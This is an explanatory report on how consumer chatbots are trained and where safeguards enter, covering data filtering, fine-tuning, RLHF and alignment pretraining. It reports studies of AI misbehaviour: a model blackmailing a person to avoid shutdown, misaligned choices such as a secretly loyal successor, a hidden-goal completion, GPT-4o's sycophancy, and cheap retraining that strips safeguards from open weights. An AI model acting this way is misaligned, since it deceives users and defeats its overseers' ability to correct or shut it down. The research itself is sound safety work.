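# Safeguards in the training of consumer chatbots: data, fine-tuning and optimisation

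## How is a consumer chatbot trained, and where can safeguards enter?

A consumer chatbot is a computer program that talks with members of the public on any subject they raise. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, is the best known. Such a chatbot is built on a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it is given. Developers train the model in stages, each of which gives them a different kind of control over its later behaviour. They choose the documents it learns from, then supply examples of good replies, and near the end decide which replies get a high score. A safeguard in training is any use of these controls that makes harmful behaviour less likely.

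Large companies publish little about how they train their chatbots, so the easiest example to follow is Olmo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The institute released the model with the data and code for every stage, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes its training. The model is small by commercial standards, with 7 or 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and is not a mass-market product, but its training stages follow the usual order. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) roughly outlines the same sequence for ChatGPT, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on an open model trained with AMD chips, shows that it was still in use in September 2026.

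### From web text to a base model

Pretraining, the first and longest stage, teaches the model to predict text. The training procedure shows the model a passage, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters to make a better prediction slightly more likely. Olmo's developers began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They removed 84.6% of these by filtering out pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, then documents that were too short, too repetitive or not in English. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion documents. The developers sorted these by topic and quality, then added scientific papers and computer code to produce a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens.

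Most of this filtering is meant to make the model more capable, and any gain in safety is a by-product. The partial exceptions are the adult blocklist and the team's search of its scientific PDFs for private material, such as bank statements, which led it to drop 4.9% of the files. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a clearer safeguard in a commercial product, which is filtering sexual material involving children out of the training data.

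A developer who wants to change the training documents after the base model is built has to repeat most of the training. The larger Olmo reasoning model took 56 days to train, with about 47 spent on the stages up to the base model and about nine on everything afterwards. A mistake in the later stages takes much less time to fix, which is probably one reason why so much safety work happens late.

Midtraining has no settled definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the word for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with more specialised text than pretraining and more text than post-training. Olmo's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining amount, with a large share of mathematics, code and question-and-answer pairs. The developer still controls which documents the model is trained on, but selects them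 much more strictly than in pretraining. About 6% of Olmo's midtraining mix consisted of instructions with replies, some of them from Tülu 3, an earlier collection by the same institute. Since Tülu 3 contains safety prompts, Olmo was probably trained on examples of how to handle a dangerous request before its fine-tuning began. The team's purpose was to prepare the model for later stages in general, but a developer could deliberately add such examples during midtraining as a safeguard.

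Pretraining produces a base model, which makes a poor conversation partner. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gives the example of a large base model from Meta that received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, executive orders, plant breeders' rights and calendar trivia, much as a scraped web page might. An assistant asked the same thing gave only Bush's name and his years in office. A base model continues whatever text it receives, including a dangerous question.

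### Fine-tuning on example replies

Supervised fine-tuning continues the prediction exercise on conversations supplied by the developer. Markers show which words belong to the user and which to the assistant, and the procedure corrects the model only on the assistant's words, so the model practises answering requests but not writing them. OpenAI takes its ideal replies from people and from existing models. Olmo's developers relied heavily on other companies' models, so Olmo learned some of its style of replying from them.

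Olmo's chat version, Instruct, was trained on about 2.15 million prompts at this stage. Roughly 110,000 of them, or one in twenty, came from three safety collections, including one built around jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving an answer it should withhold). The safeguards here are the examples themselves, which pair risky requests with the replies the developer wants.

The Olmo team tested whether adding its safety prompts to a basic training mixture affected a model's other abilities. The average score over eight tests fell from 29.0 to 27.0 with the chat recipe and rose from 39.2 to 40.9 with the reasoning recipe. These were small trial runs on earlier models, and they don't settle whether the prompts help or harm other abilities.

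### Optimisation against a score

Each example shows the model one good reply, but not which of two passable replies is better or what to avoid. The model learns both in the optimisation stage, from comparisons and scores.

The simpler route trains the model directly on pairs of replies. Olmo's developers assembled about 260,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, and trained the model to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. About 27,000 of these prompts concerned safety. For many pairs, the team assumed that a large model's reply was better than a much smaller model's, and no person compared the two.

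The older route, RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), goes through a reward model. This is a language model that developers have adapted to output a single number, its estimate of how good a reply is. Its training data are records of choices: for a prompt x, a judge saw two replies, y and y′, and picked one. Write r(x, y) for the score of reply y. The standard assumption, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, links scores to choices like this:

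P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

Under the formula, a judge is equally likely to pick either of two replies with equal scores, and picks y about 88% of the time if y scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The score r estimates what judges prefer, and the formula has no term for truth or the user's welfare, so a reply can score highly through any quality that sways judges.

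The developer then trains the chatbot to raise its score, with a brake. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, slightly simplified, the aim is to find the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

In words: the average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Here π stands for the model in training, regarded as a set of probabilities over all possible replies to a prompt, and π₀ for the model as it was when this stage began. The term E[r(x, y)] is the average score of replies drawn from π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved. To compute it, take a reply that π produces, divide the probability that π gives it by the probability that π₀ gave it, take the logarithm, and average this over π's replies. The result is zero if nothing has changed, and it becomes large when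 π favours replies that π₀ would hardly ever have produced. The number β sets the pressure. A large β makes the penalty cheap and lets the model chase the score; a small β holds it near its start. (Lambert multiplies the penalty by β where Shapira and colleagues divide by it, so in his book a large β means more caution.)

The constraint is there because r only approximates human preferences. The reward model was trained on a limited set of comparisons, so if the chatbot's replies become very different from the text in that set, bad replies can score well.

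Under the best possible π for this objective, which real training only approximates, each reply's probability is proportional to its probability under π₀ times exp(β × r(x, y)). Suppose the starting model mentions a crisis line in 20% of its replies to a despairing message, and the reward model scores those replies one point higher than the rest. With β = 1 the share rises to 40%, and with β = 3 to 83%. A bad habit would spread just as fast if the judges liked it as much. Because the formula multiplies, a reply with zero probability under π₀ still has zero probability afterwards, whatever its score, so the optimisation stage can only increase the probability of replies that the earlier stages made possible.

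Some developers now omit the penalty. Ettinger and colleagues dropped it from Olmo's reinforcement learning, described this as common practice, and reported that it did not lead to over-optimisation. But much of their reward came from checks that are hard to game, such as whether a calculation is right or a program passes its tests. For open-ended chat, they had another language model grade each reply between 0 and 1. It is doubtful that their result carries over to a reward learned from human approval, where a reply can please people without being good.

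OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT with a mixture of reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's written statement of how its models should behave. The developer chooses the signals and their weights, so a safeguard at this stage is a signal that penalises harmful replies and has enough weight that the others don't override it. OpenAI got the balance wrong in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. Olmo had a much milder problem, a small drop in safety scores during training. Its 32-billion-parameter chat version averaged 92.1 on safety tests after fine-tuning, 88.9 after training on pairs and 89.5 at the end; the smaller version went from 89.5 to 87.6. The team's reinforcement-learning data had separate categories for mathematics, code, precise instructions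 and general chat, but none for safety.

### After launch

Developers continue to change a public chatbot after its release. In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. Each involved new post-training, and often combined many small changes that staff had first tested separately. Each round can disrupt behaviour that an earlier round established. At this stage the developer controls whether to release the update, and the safeguard is a test that can block the release. OpenAI runs automated evaluations, has experienced staff talk to the candidate model, and tries it on a small group of users. In May 2025 it described its blocking safety tests as "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". It also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health, but it had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and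 promised to add one.

### Two kinds of harm

Malicious use is only half of the problem. It occurs when a chatbot helps somebody who wants to do damage, for instance by explaining how to make a weapon. The victims are people other than the user, the danger comes from specific information, and a single message often reveals the user's purpose. For this kind of harm, it makes sense to keep the knowledge out of the model or train the model to refuse.

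The other kind falls on the user. A chatbot can flatter someone into a bad decision, become a substitute for company, agree with a delusion, or give poor advice in a crisis. There may be no forbidden fact anywhere in the conversation, and every reply may look harmless, even kind, when read alone. Refusal is a poor remedy too, since turning away a person in despair can itself do harm. What the situation calls for is better judgement in the reply, and this is harder to write down as a rule or a score. (The two kinds meet in the user who asks for a method of self-harm, where the person to refuse and the person to protect are the same.)

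The evidence for the second kind is still uneven. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) cites media reports of suicide, attempted homicide and delusions in people attached to a chatbot, and two of its authors saw similar patterns in British clinics among patients with emerging psychosis or mania. The paper acknowledges that cause is difficult to infer from such cases. It also cites two studies from OpenAI and MIT that linked heavy use to loneliness and emotional dependence, mostly in the most isolated participants, but lonely people may use chatbots more. Still, the paper's explanation, based on feedback loops between user and chatbot, gives developers reason to look beyond the content of single messages.

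### What sets consumer chatbots apart

A consumer chatbot uses one model for everything, whereas a company that builds a narrow tool, say for summarising contracts, can decide in advance what it is for and who may use it. The chatbot may use the same parameters to debug a program and to console someone, so training that makes it warmer or more obliging for one purpose also does so for the other. Dohnány and colleagues report estimates that 2% to 24% of use is for companionship, support or personal advice, a range too wide to establish the true share. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus.

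The company also does not choose its users, who need no training and some of whom are children. In October 2025 OpenAI was building a system to estimate whether a user is under 18, so that minors and users whose age remained unclear would get a more protected version of ChatGPT. The Chinese outlet DoNews, in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), relays a Bloomberg report from early December that puts ChatGPT above 1.2 billion weekly users. At that scale, a remaining fault that affected one user in 100,000 would reach 12,000 people a week.

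Conversations with consumer chatbots take place in private and can go on for days, unlike the exchanges in training data. Olmo's developers saw a need for practice in longer exchanges and added synthetic ones to their preference data, but these made up only 10,000 of the 260,000 prompts. Memory extends interactions further by carrying details from one conversation into the next. OpenAI has seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but no evidence that it does so broadly. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can switch memory off.

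The training measures above change the model itself. Companies also run filters alongside it while people use it. A classifier checks what goes in or comes out, and a blocklist stops known material. OpenAI screens text, images and audio this way, partly with lists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child-abuse images. Engineers can revise a filter without retraining the model, and it works well on material that somebody has already identified. But it can miss problems its makers did not anticipate. Dohnány and colleagues point out that content filters catch overt danger, such as explicit talk of suicide, but are fairly insensitive to a belief that hardens slowly over many messages. If a company publishes its model for others to run, they get the trained behaviour but not the company's filter. Training also shapes every reply, including those that no filter would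 flag. Its effects are uncertain, however, because nobody can list everything a model has learned, and an unusual prompt may draw out different behaviour. In practice, filters and training depend on each other. OpenAI's router detects signs of acute distress and passes that part of the conversation to a different model, whose reply depends on how it was trained.

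## What does removing harmful material from the training data achieve?

Data filtering is the earliest safeguard. Developers remove chosen documents or passages from the corpus before training begins, so the base model never learns from them. The model then has less harmful knowledge for refusal training to suppress or a jailbreak to extract. Public experiments on removing an entire dangerous subject are recent, and most concern biology, medicine or hacking.

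### How a filter works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filtering pipeline in unusual detail. The team, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, wanted to stop a model from learning biology that could help somebody make a weapon. They used 24,453 specialist papers, on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. These papers are closely related to such knowledge but fairly harmless in themselves.

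The first step is a blocklist. A language model went through 15,231 of the papers and extracted technical terms that seldom appear in ordinary text. After some pruning, 6,178 terms remained, and a program searched every document in the corpus for them. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the pretraining corpus, went straight into the training data. This method is crude but takes very little compute, and in tests it caught 98% of the target documents. However, only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged belonged to the target, depending on the test set, which isn't surprising because the list includes terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

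The flagged documents then go to a classifier, a small language model that scores each one from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to belong to the target. The team trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so another model rewrote many of them as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same knowledge in other forms. The classifier scores long documents in pieces, and one high-scoring piece is enough to exclude the whole document.

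Next, the developer has to choose a threshold, the score above which a document goes out. Suppose a corpus holds a million documents, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the classifier performs as follows (the figures are invented):

| Threshold | Harmful documents removed | Harmful documents missed | Useful documents lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 700 | 300 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 980 | 20 | 50,000 |

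Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 removes 200 more harmful documents, but also 8,000 useful ones, or 40 for each harmful one. The next reduction removes only 80 more harmful documents and 40,000 useful ones, or 500 for each. Whether this second reduction is worthwhile depends on how much a model can learn from the last hundred harmful documents and how much it loses without the useful ones. The loss may be larger than it looks. Mohri (2026) found in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that large, thoroughly trained models benefit even from text that developers would normally discard as poor.

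O'Brien and colleagues preferred to filter too much rather than too little. In their midtraining data, a threshold of 0.5 removed 2% of the documents and a threshold of 0.0105 removed 5%. They used the lower threshold in their main experiments.

Losing a random 5% of documents would hardly matter, but the 5% that a biology filter removes is largely scientific writing, and losing it might make the model worse at science in general. As a last step, the team therefore replaced the filtered documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. They also used a little of the remaining text twice when training the filtered models, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. Building and running the whole pipeline added less than 1% to the training computation.

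### A model that never learned the biology

The team trained a series of 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They tested dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions with four options each. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped the questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never sees the options together. Its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question.

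| Filter | Dangerous knowledge, multiple choice | Dangerous knowledge, options hidden | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist alone throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist alone in pretraining, blocklist and classifier in midtraining | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

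The filtered models did no better than guessing when the answer options were hidden. On the multiple-choice version, they lost only about half of their lead over chance. Some of the remaining lead may be skill at multiple-choice tests, although the team had already removed the most obvious shortcuts. General ability hardly changed. The worst result was a 1.7-point fall, with the blocklist alone, on a test covering 57 school and university subjects, some of them biological.

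A low score could also mean that the filter had removed practice material for multiple-choice exams. To check, the team gave the unfiltered model and one filtered model extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about two points on the dangerous questions, so the gap between them remained. It is therefore more likely that the filtered model scored low because it lacked the knowledge.

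Filtering the training data can make a model's safeguards harder to remove. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and train it further to remove its safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues imitated a determined attempt by training their filtered models on the material that the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the parameters) and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining generally failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as the post-training methods in the comparison.

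Most people who use a consumer chatbot never change its parameters, so this protects them only indirectly. The study's result on further training with harmless text is more relevant, because companies often retrain their own chatbots. Continued training on encyclopaedia text quickly disabled circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous material, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of that material. A safeguard in the base model might therefore survive routine updates that can weaken safeguards added later.

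Filtering had no such advantage against attacks through the prompt alone. It did better than circuit breaking against automatically generated attack strings, but worse when the prompt contained 16 examples of dangerous questions with answers. Combining the two methods worked best overall. The team also tried mixing deliberately false biology into midtraining, but this brought no convincing gain and often raised the model's score on the dangerous questions.

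### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to accept or reject a whole text, so it either discards a long, useful article because of one harmful paragraph or keeps the paragraph to save the article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, score every token instead, so their filter can remove a clause about food poisoning from an article on growing vegetables and leave the rest. They had reason to think that short passages matter, because GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had picked up some French from scattered phrases in English documents.

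The models were too small to show real ability with weapons, so the researchers instead filtered out medicine and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. The milder of their two filters leaves medical tokens in the context but doesn't train the model to predict them. The stricter one replaces each medical token with a blank marker.

To compare token filtering with document filtering, they trained models of 521 million parameters on corpora from which the filters had removed 3% to 50% of the tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering consistently reduced ability in biology less. The difference between the two methods grew with model size. After strict token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. After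 document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, while their results in other subjects held up, apart from a slight fall in biology.

The factor of 7,000 measures skill at predicting medical prose in a fairly small model, so it should not be read as a general safety margin. It also depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's decisions, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A lower threshold can compensate if the model is large enough, but it reduces performance in every area. They also suspect that the trend could reverse in very large models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

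Filtering might complicate the next stage of training, because a model with no knowledge of a subject may fail to recognise the questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning their chat models to decline health questions and answer everything else. On new questions, the model with strict token filtering declined health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford attribute the success of token filtering to the fact that the model only has to distinguish words it was trained to predict from words it was not, which is easy to learn.

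### The price of putting the knowledge back

Researchers have also tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids much as chatbots learn from text. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, the effects of mutations. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters and removed viral proteins from the training data of some of them. The filtered models made worse predictions about viral proteins, but their predictions about other proteins were nearly the same.

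Here too the effect grew with size. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. The damage was concentrated in one family, the retroviruses, which accounted for about three-quarters of the largest model's loss in predicting viral sequences and was the only family with a clear fall in mutation prediction.

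The team then trained the filtered models on the missing sequences, which restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end processor and cost $47 to $79. By the same calculation, one run of the retraining in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. Filtering resists retraining better than other safeguards do, but overcoming that resistance costs very little.

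O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, but argue that obtaining suitable text to train on is harder. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and producing truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. Their argument is plausible for weapons, but the difficulty of obtaining data gives no protection where the missing data is public, as with the protein sequences.

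Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, try to make the removed knowledge harder to restore. They alternate ordinary training on a filtered corpus with steps that make the model worse at predicting medical text. At one billion parameters, bringing such a model up to the level of one trained on unfiltered data took over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as it did after filtering alone. The method also affects performance on text the developer wants to keep, but this trade-off improved as the models grew.

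### Filtering in released models

Many developers say they filter their training data, but few explain how. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues looked at the leading laboratories' documents and found none that gave precise details of what the company had removed, how much, by what method, and how it had judged the result. Rathi and Radford cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic as evidence that document filtering suppresses knowledge related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but an experiment of that kind doesn't show what data a company uses to train a finished product.

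The Chinese company Moonshot provided a rare comparison when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The launch post describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, available in the company's consumer apps, with the weights to be released later. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at breaking into software as post-training increased. The company traced the improvement to security-related text in the midtraining data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

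Moonshot measured the effect of removing security material from the training data with its own test, on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to produce a working attack. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version, trained without it, solved 81%. Constantin (2026) also reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the older K3 had solved 33.3%. The new training therefore raised the score by 57 points, and removing the security material lowered it by less than ten.

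Several things could explain the modest effect. Moonshot acted on midtraining and reinforcement learning, so K3 presumably kept whatever it had learned about security in pretraining. Attacking software also draws on the same skills as repairing it, which the company wanted to keep. The test also supplies the source code, so the model can work out much of the answer by reading it. *Deep Ignorance* targeted specialist facts from a small part of the corpus, which are much easier to remove than a skill that draws on ordinary programming.

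Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep an open release from advancing what freely available models can do in cyberattacks, and it argued that defenders benefit from access too. A small reduction in capability may be enough for that aim, but it is weak protection against misuse, since the released model still succeeds at four in five tasks.

### What filtering leaves in place

A filtered model can still use harmful information supplied in the conversation. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put each abstract in the prompt along with its question. The filtered models then answered well. A chatbot with web search can fetch such a passage by itself. Circuit breaking protected against supplied text, but no defence in the study withstood supplied text combined with retraining. The team points out that a person who can find the passage online gains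 little from having a chatbot repeat it. A company that keeps its model's parameters private could even make use of this weakness by connecting a filtered model to a specialist database only for vetted researchers.

Behaviour is harder to filter out than knowledge. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the models were not reliably safer, and in some tests they resisted attacks less well than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a few documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness or willingness to go along with harmful requests needs no particular fact and can emerge from almost anything. This is a hypothesis, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the research, in which filtering is more effective against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. Rathi and Radford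 expect their method to extend to behaviour, for instance by filtering out stories about misbehaving AI, but they did not test this.

If the hypothesis is right, filtering can do little about flattery, emotional dependence or agreement with a delusion. A model does not learn to agree too readily from any particular set of documents, and nobody could remove every example of a person being agreeable.

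Facts do matter for suicide, drugs and abuse, but the harmful facts and the helpful ones are often the same. A page that states how much of a common painkiller is dangerous could guide somebody who wants to die, but a parent whose child has swallowed the tablets needs the same figure. A survivor's account of abuse contains the words and events that a blocklist would target. Filtering by subject would remove such text, leaving the model with less information about the situations in which users are most vulnerable. Filtering by purpose would avoid this, but it requires labels for what each passage is for, which depends on the reader.

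Choosing the labels also means deciding whose speech counts as harmful. O'Brien and colleagues review earlier research on web filters, which found cultural bias in moderation and difficulty with the internet's many languages. Their own web corpus was in English. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, notes that a modern classifier can remove a viewpoint as well as a dangerous technique. Users would have trouble noticing a missing viewpoint, because a gap in the training data produces no refusal message.

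These experiments tested models on exam questions, the prediction of specialist text and attacks on software. They did not measure harm to ordinary users, so they provide almost no evidence on whether a filtered chatbot would be safer for a lonely teenager or somebody in a crisis. Developers may not yet filter training data for specific harms of this kind. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work.

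The nearest evidence comes from the health questions in Rathi and Radford's study, which members of the public often search for. Before refusal training, the token-filtered model gave fluent nonsense, for example that bone cysts are a type of bacteria, or that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. Its answers were correct at most a tenth as often as those of the unfiltered model. Refusal training can replace such answers with a polite refusal, but only for the subject as a whole. The filtered models could tell medical text from other text but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. If the same holds for self-harm, a filtered chatbot could learn to decline the topic but would struggle to distinguish a request for a method from a request for help.

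## Can material added to the training data make a chatbot behave better?

Filtering does not remove flattery and similar habits, because they don't come from any particular set of documents. A developer can instead add text that shows better behaviour, such as stories, news reports and essays about AI systems that treat people well, to the ordinary web pages used in pretraining or midtraining.

To predict the next line of a story, a base model has to learn what its characters would say. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a chatbot's assistant is also a character. Post-training refines it, but much of it comes from the people, robots and fictional AIs in the pretraining text. They describe a test in which Claude, the chatbot of the American company Anthropic, was given the opening of a reply that already contained words about hiding a secret goal. Claude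 completed the sentence with "making paperclips". Paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and they find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged that goal.

Plain statements about an assistant can change its behaviour too. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When prompted to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although the training had included no examples of such answers. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour their theory explains, but their paper, Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, suggests that developers add more positive "AI role models" to the training data to compete with characters such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator.

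### An experiment with good and bad examples

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in the text about AI they learned from. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. The first had ordinary web text. For the second, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two had ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents written by other language models, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

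The team tested the models on 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. One action is "misaligned", meaning it goes against what the AI's developers and users intend, usually in a way that would bring the AI more power or freedom. In a typical question, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the current AI's goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and a textbook on AI safety.

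For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, the team generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI made the good choice and as many in which it made the bad one. They took the form of research papers, news stories, lectures or film plots, and explained why the AI had avoided the alternative. The team wrote no documents for the 1,503 textbook questions, so these test whether the effect extends to new situations.

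| Change to the training data | Misaligned choices, base model | Same, textbook questions | Misaligned choices after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad examples added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Good examples added in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 14% |

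The first and last columns of figures are for the article questions. Post-training followed Olmo 3's recipe for fine-tuning and training on ranked pairs, without reinforcement learning. For the last column, the model also had an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

Adding good examples worked much better than filtering, and removing the AI text as well brought little further gain. The effect also appeared on the textbook questions, but these had the same format as the article questions, were written by the same model and dealt with similar dangers.

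Developers can use this method without repeating pretraining. Adding about 500 million tokens of good examples only in midtraining brought most of the benefit. Adding the same amount in a short extra stage after midtraining left the finished model at 9%, as good as adding ten times as much throughout. The organisation behind the study is moving away from full pretraining runs for this reason, according to *Announcing Geodesic Research*. The text is also cheap, at about $500 per billion tokens.

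When the bad examples ran through all of training, the finished model made fewer misaligned choices than the unchanged one (21% against 34%), but it made more when they appeared only in midtraining. The model was therefore not simply copying what it had read. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in post-training, but they have no clear explanation.

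The finished models also look less impressive when compared with Olmo 2 and Olmo 3, ordinary models of about the same size. Under the same instruction, these made misaligned choices 8% and 13% of the time without training on the added documents. Both had far more training overall, so longer conventional training might have produced some of the experiment's gain anyway.

Adding the good examples throughout training lowered the average score on seven ability tests from 49% to 45%, while adding them only late in training lowered it to 47%. Most of the four-point drop came from school science and physical common sense, and scores for following instructions did not fall. The team trained each model only once, so part of the difference may be chance.

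Further training on 728 million tokens of code and multiple-choice questions did not undo the improvement, but fine-tuning on harmful medical, financial or sporting advice did. All four main models then began to give misaligned answers on unrelated subjects, and the good examples did not reliably prevent this. Documents written for that problem may work better. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites work at Anthropic in which pretraining-style documents broke the association between cheating on a task and being a bad character in general, which stopped cheating from spreading into wider misbehaviour.

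### From multiple choice to conversation

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a test of whether effects seen when a model chooses between two written actions carry over to conversation. The company made three versions of a model the size of its o4-mini: one trained on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good examples, one on the same amount of their bad examples, and one on neither. It then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but left out safety training because that could have hidden the effect of the documents.

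On the multiple-choice questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. That order did not hold in conversation, where the tests included compliance with the Model Spec, deception in situations taken from real ChatGPT traffic, and dilemmas in fields such as health and education that called for concern about people's long-term welfare. On most of these tests, the versions trained on good and bad examples scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version with no added documents. On the welfare dilemmas, which come closest to consumer harms, the version trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples. When the three versions worked as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools, their average scores did not differ significantly.

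OpenAI tentatively suggests that the documents make AI misbehaviour more prominent to the model, and that this matters more than which choice the AI in the story makes. If so, stories about virtuous machines would be a rather crude way to improve a chatbot's behaviour. But OpenAI tested only one collection of documents on one model, without the safety training that a public chatbot would have.

Anthropic had better results with different material. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's written account of the character and values it wants the model to have, and on stories about AIs that live up to it. The main test places the model in a fictional company that is about to shut it down, and gives it the means to blackmail the person responsible. A large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail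 rate from 65% to 19%, though none of them was specifically about blackmail. The company has applied the post's methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so they are now a safeguard in a consumer chatbot.

Some of the stories are closer to the concerns of ordinary users. Anthropic generated about 12,000 in which the AI shows what the team calls good "mental health" by setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. The stories narrate the character's reasons as well as its actions, and many are simply about a hard conversation with a user. Adding them reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The team doesn't know whether the psychological theme matters or whether any stories about a kind AI would work as well. Its post also doesn't report whether users fared better in such conversations, which is the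 more important result for a consumer chatbot.

The advantage from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. *Announcing Geodesic Research* also criticises Anthropic's account for lacking the detail needed for replication.

The two companies' results may differ because of the training that came afterwards. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied this with an invented job in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the ship chosen under the charter was always the cheapest. In new cases where the charter and the lowest price conflicted, the model followed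 the charter 90% of the time. When they changed 164 of the examples to favour the cheaper ship, the figure fell to 13%.

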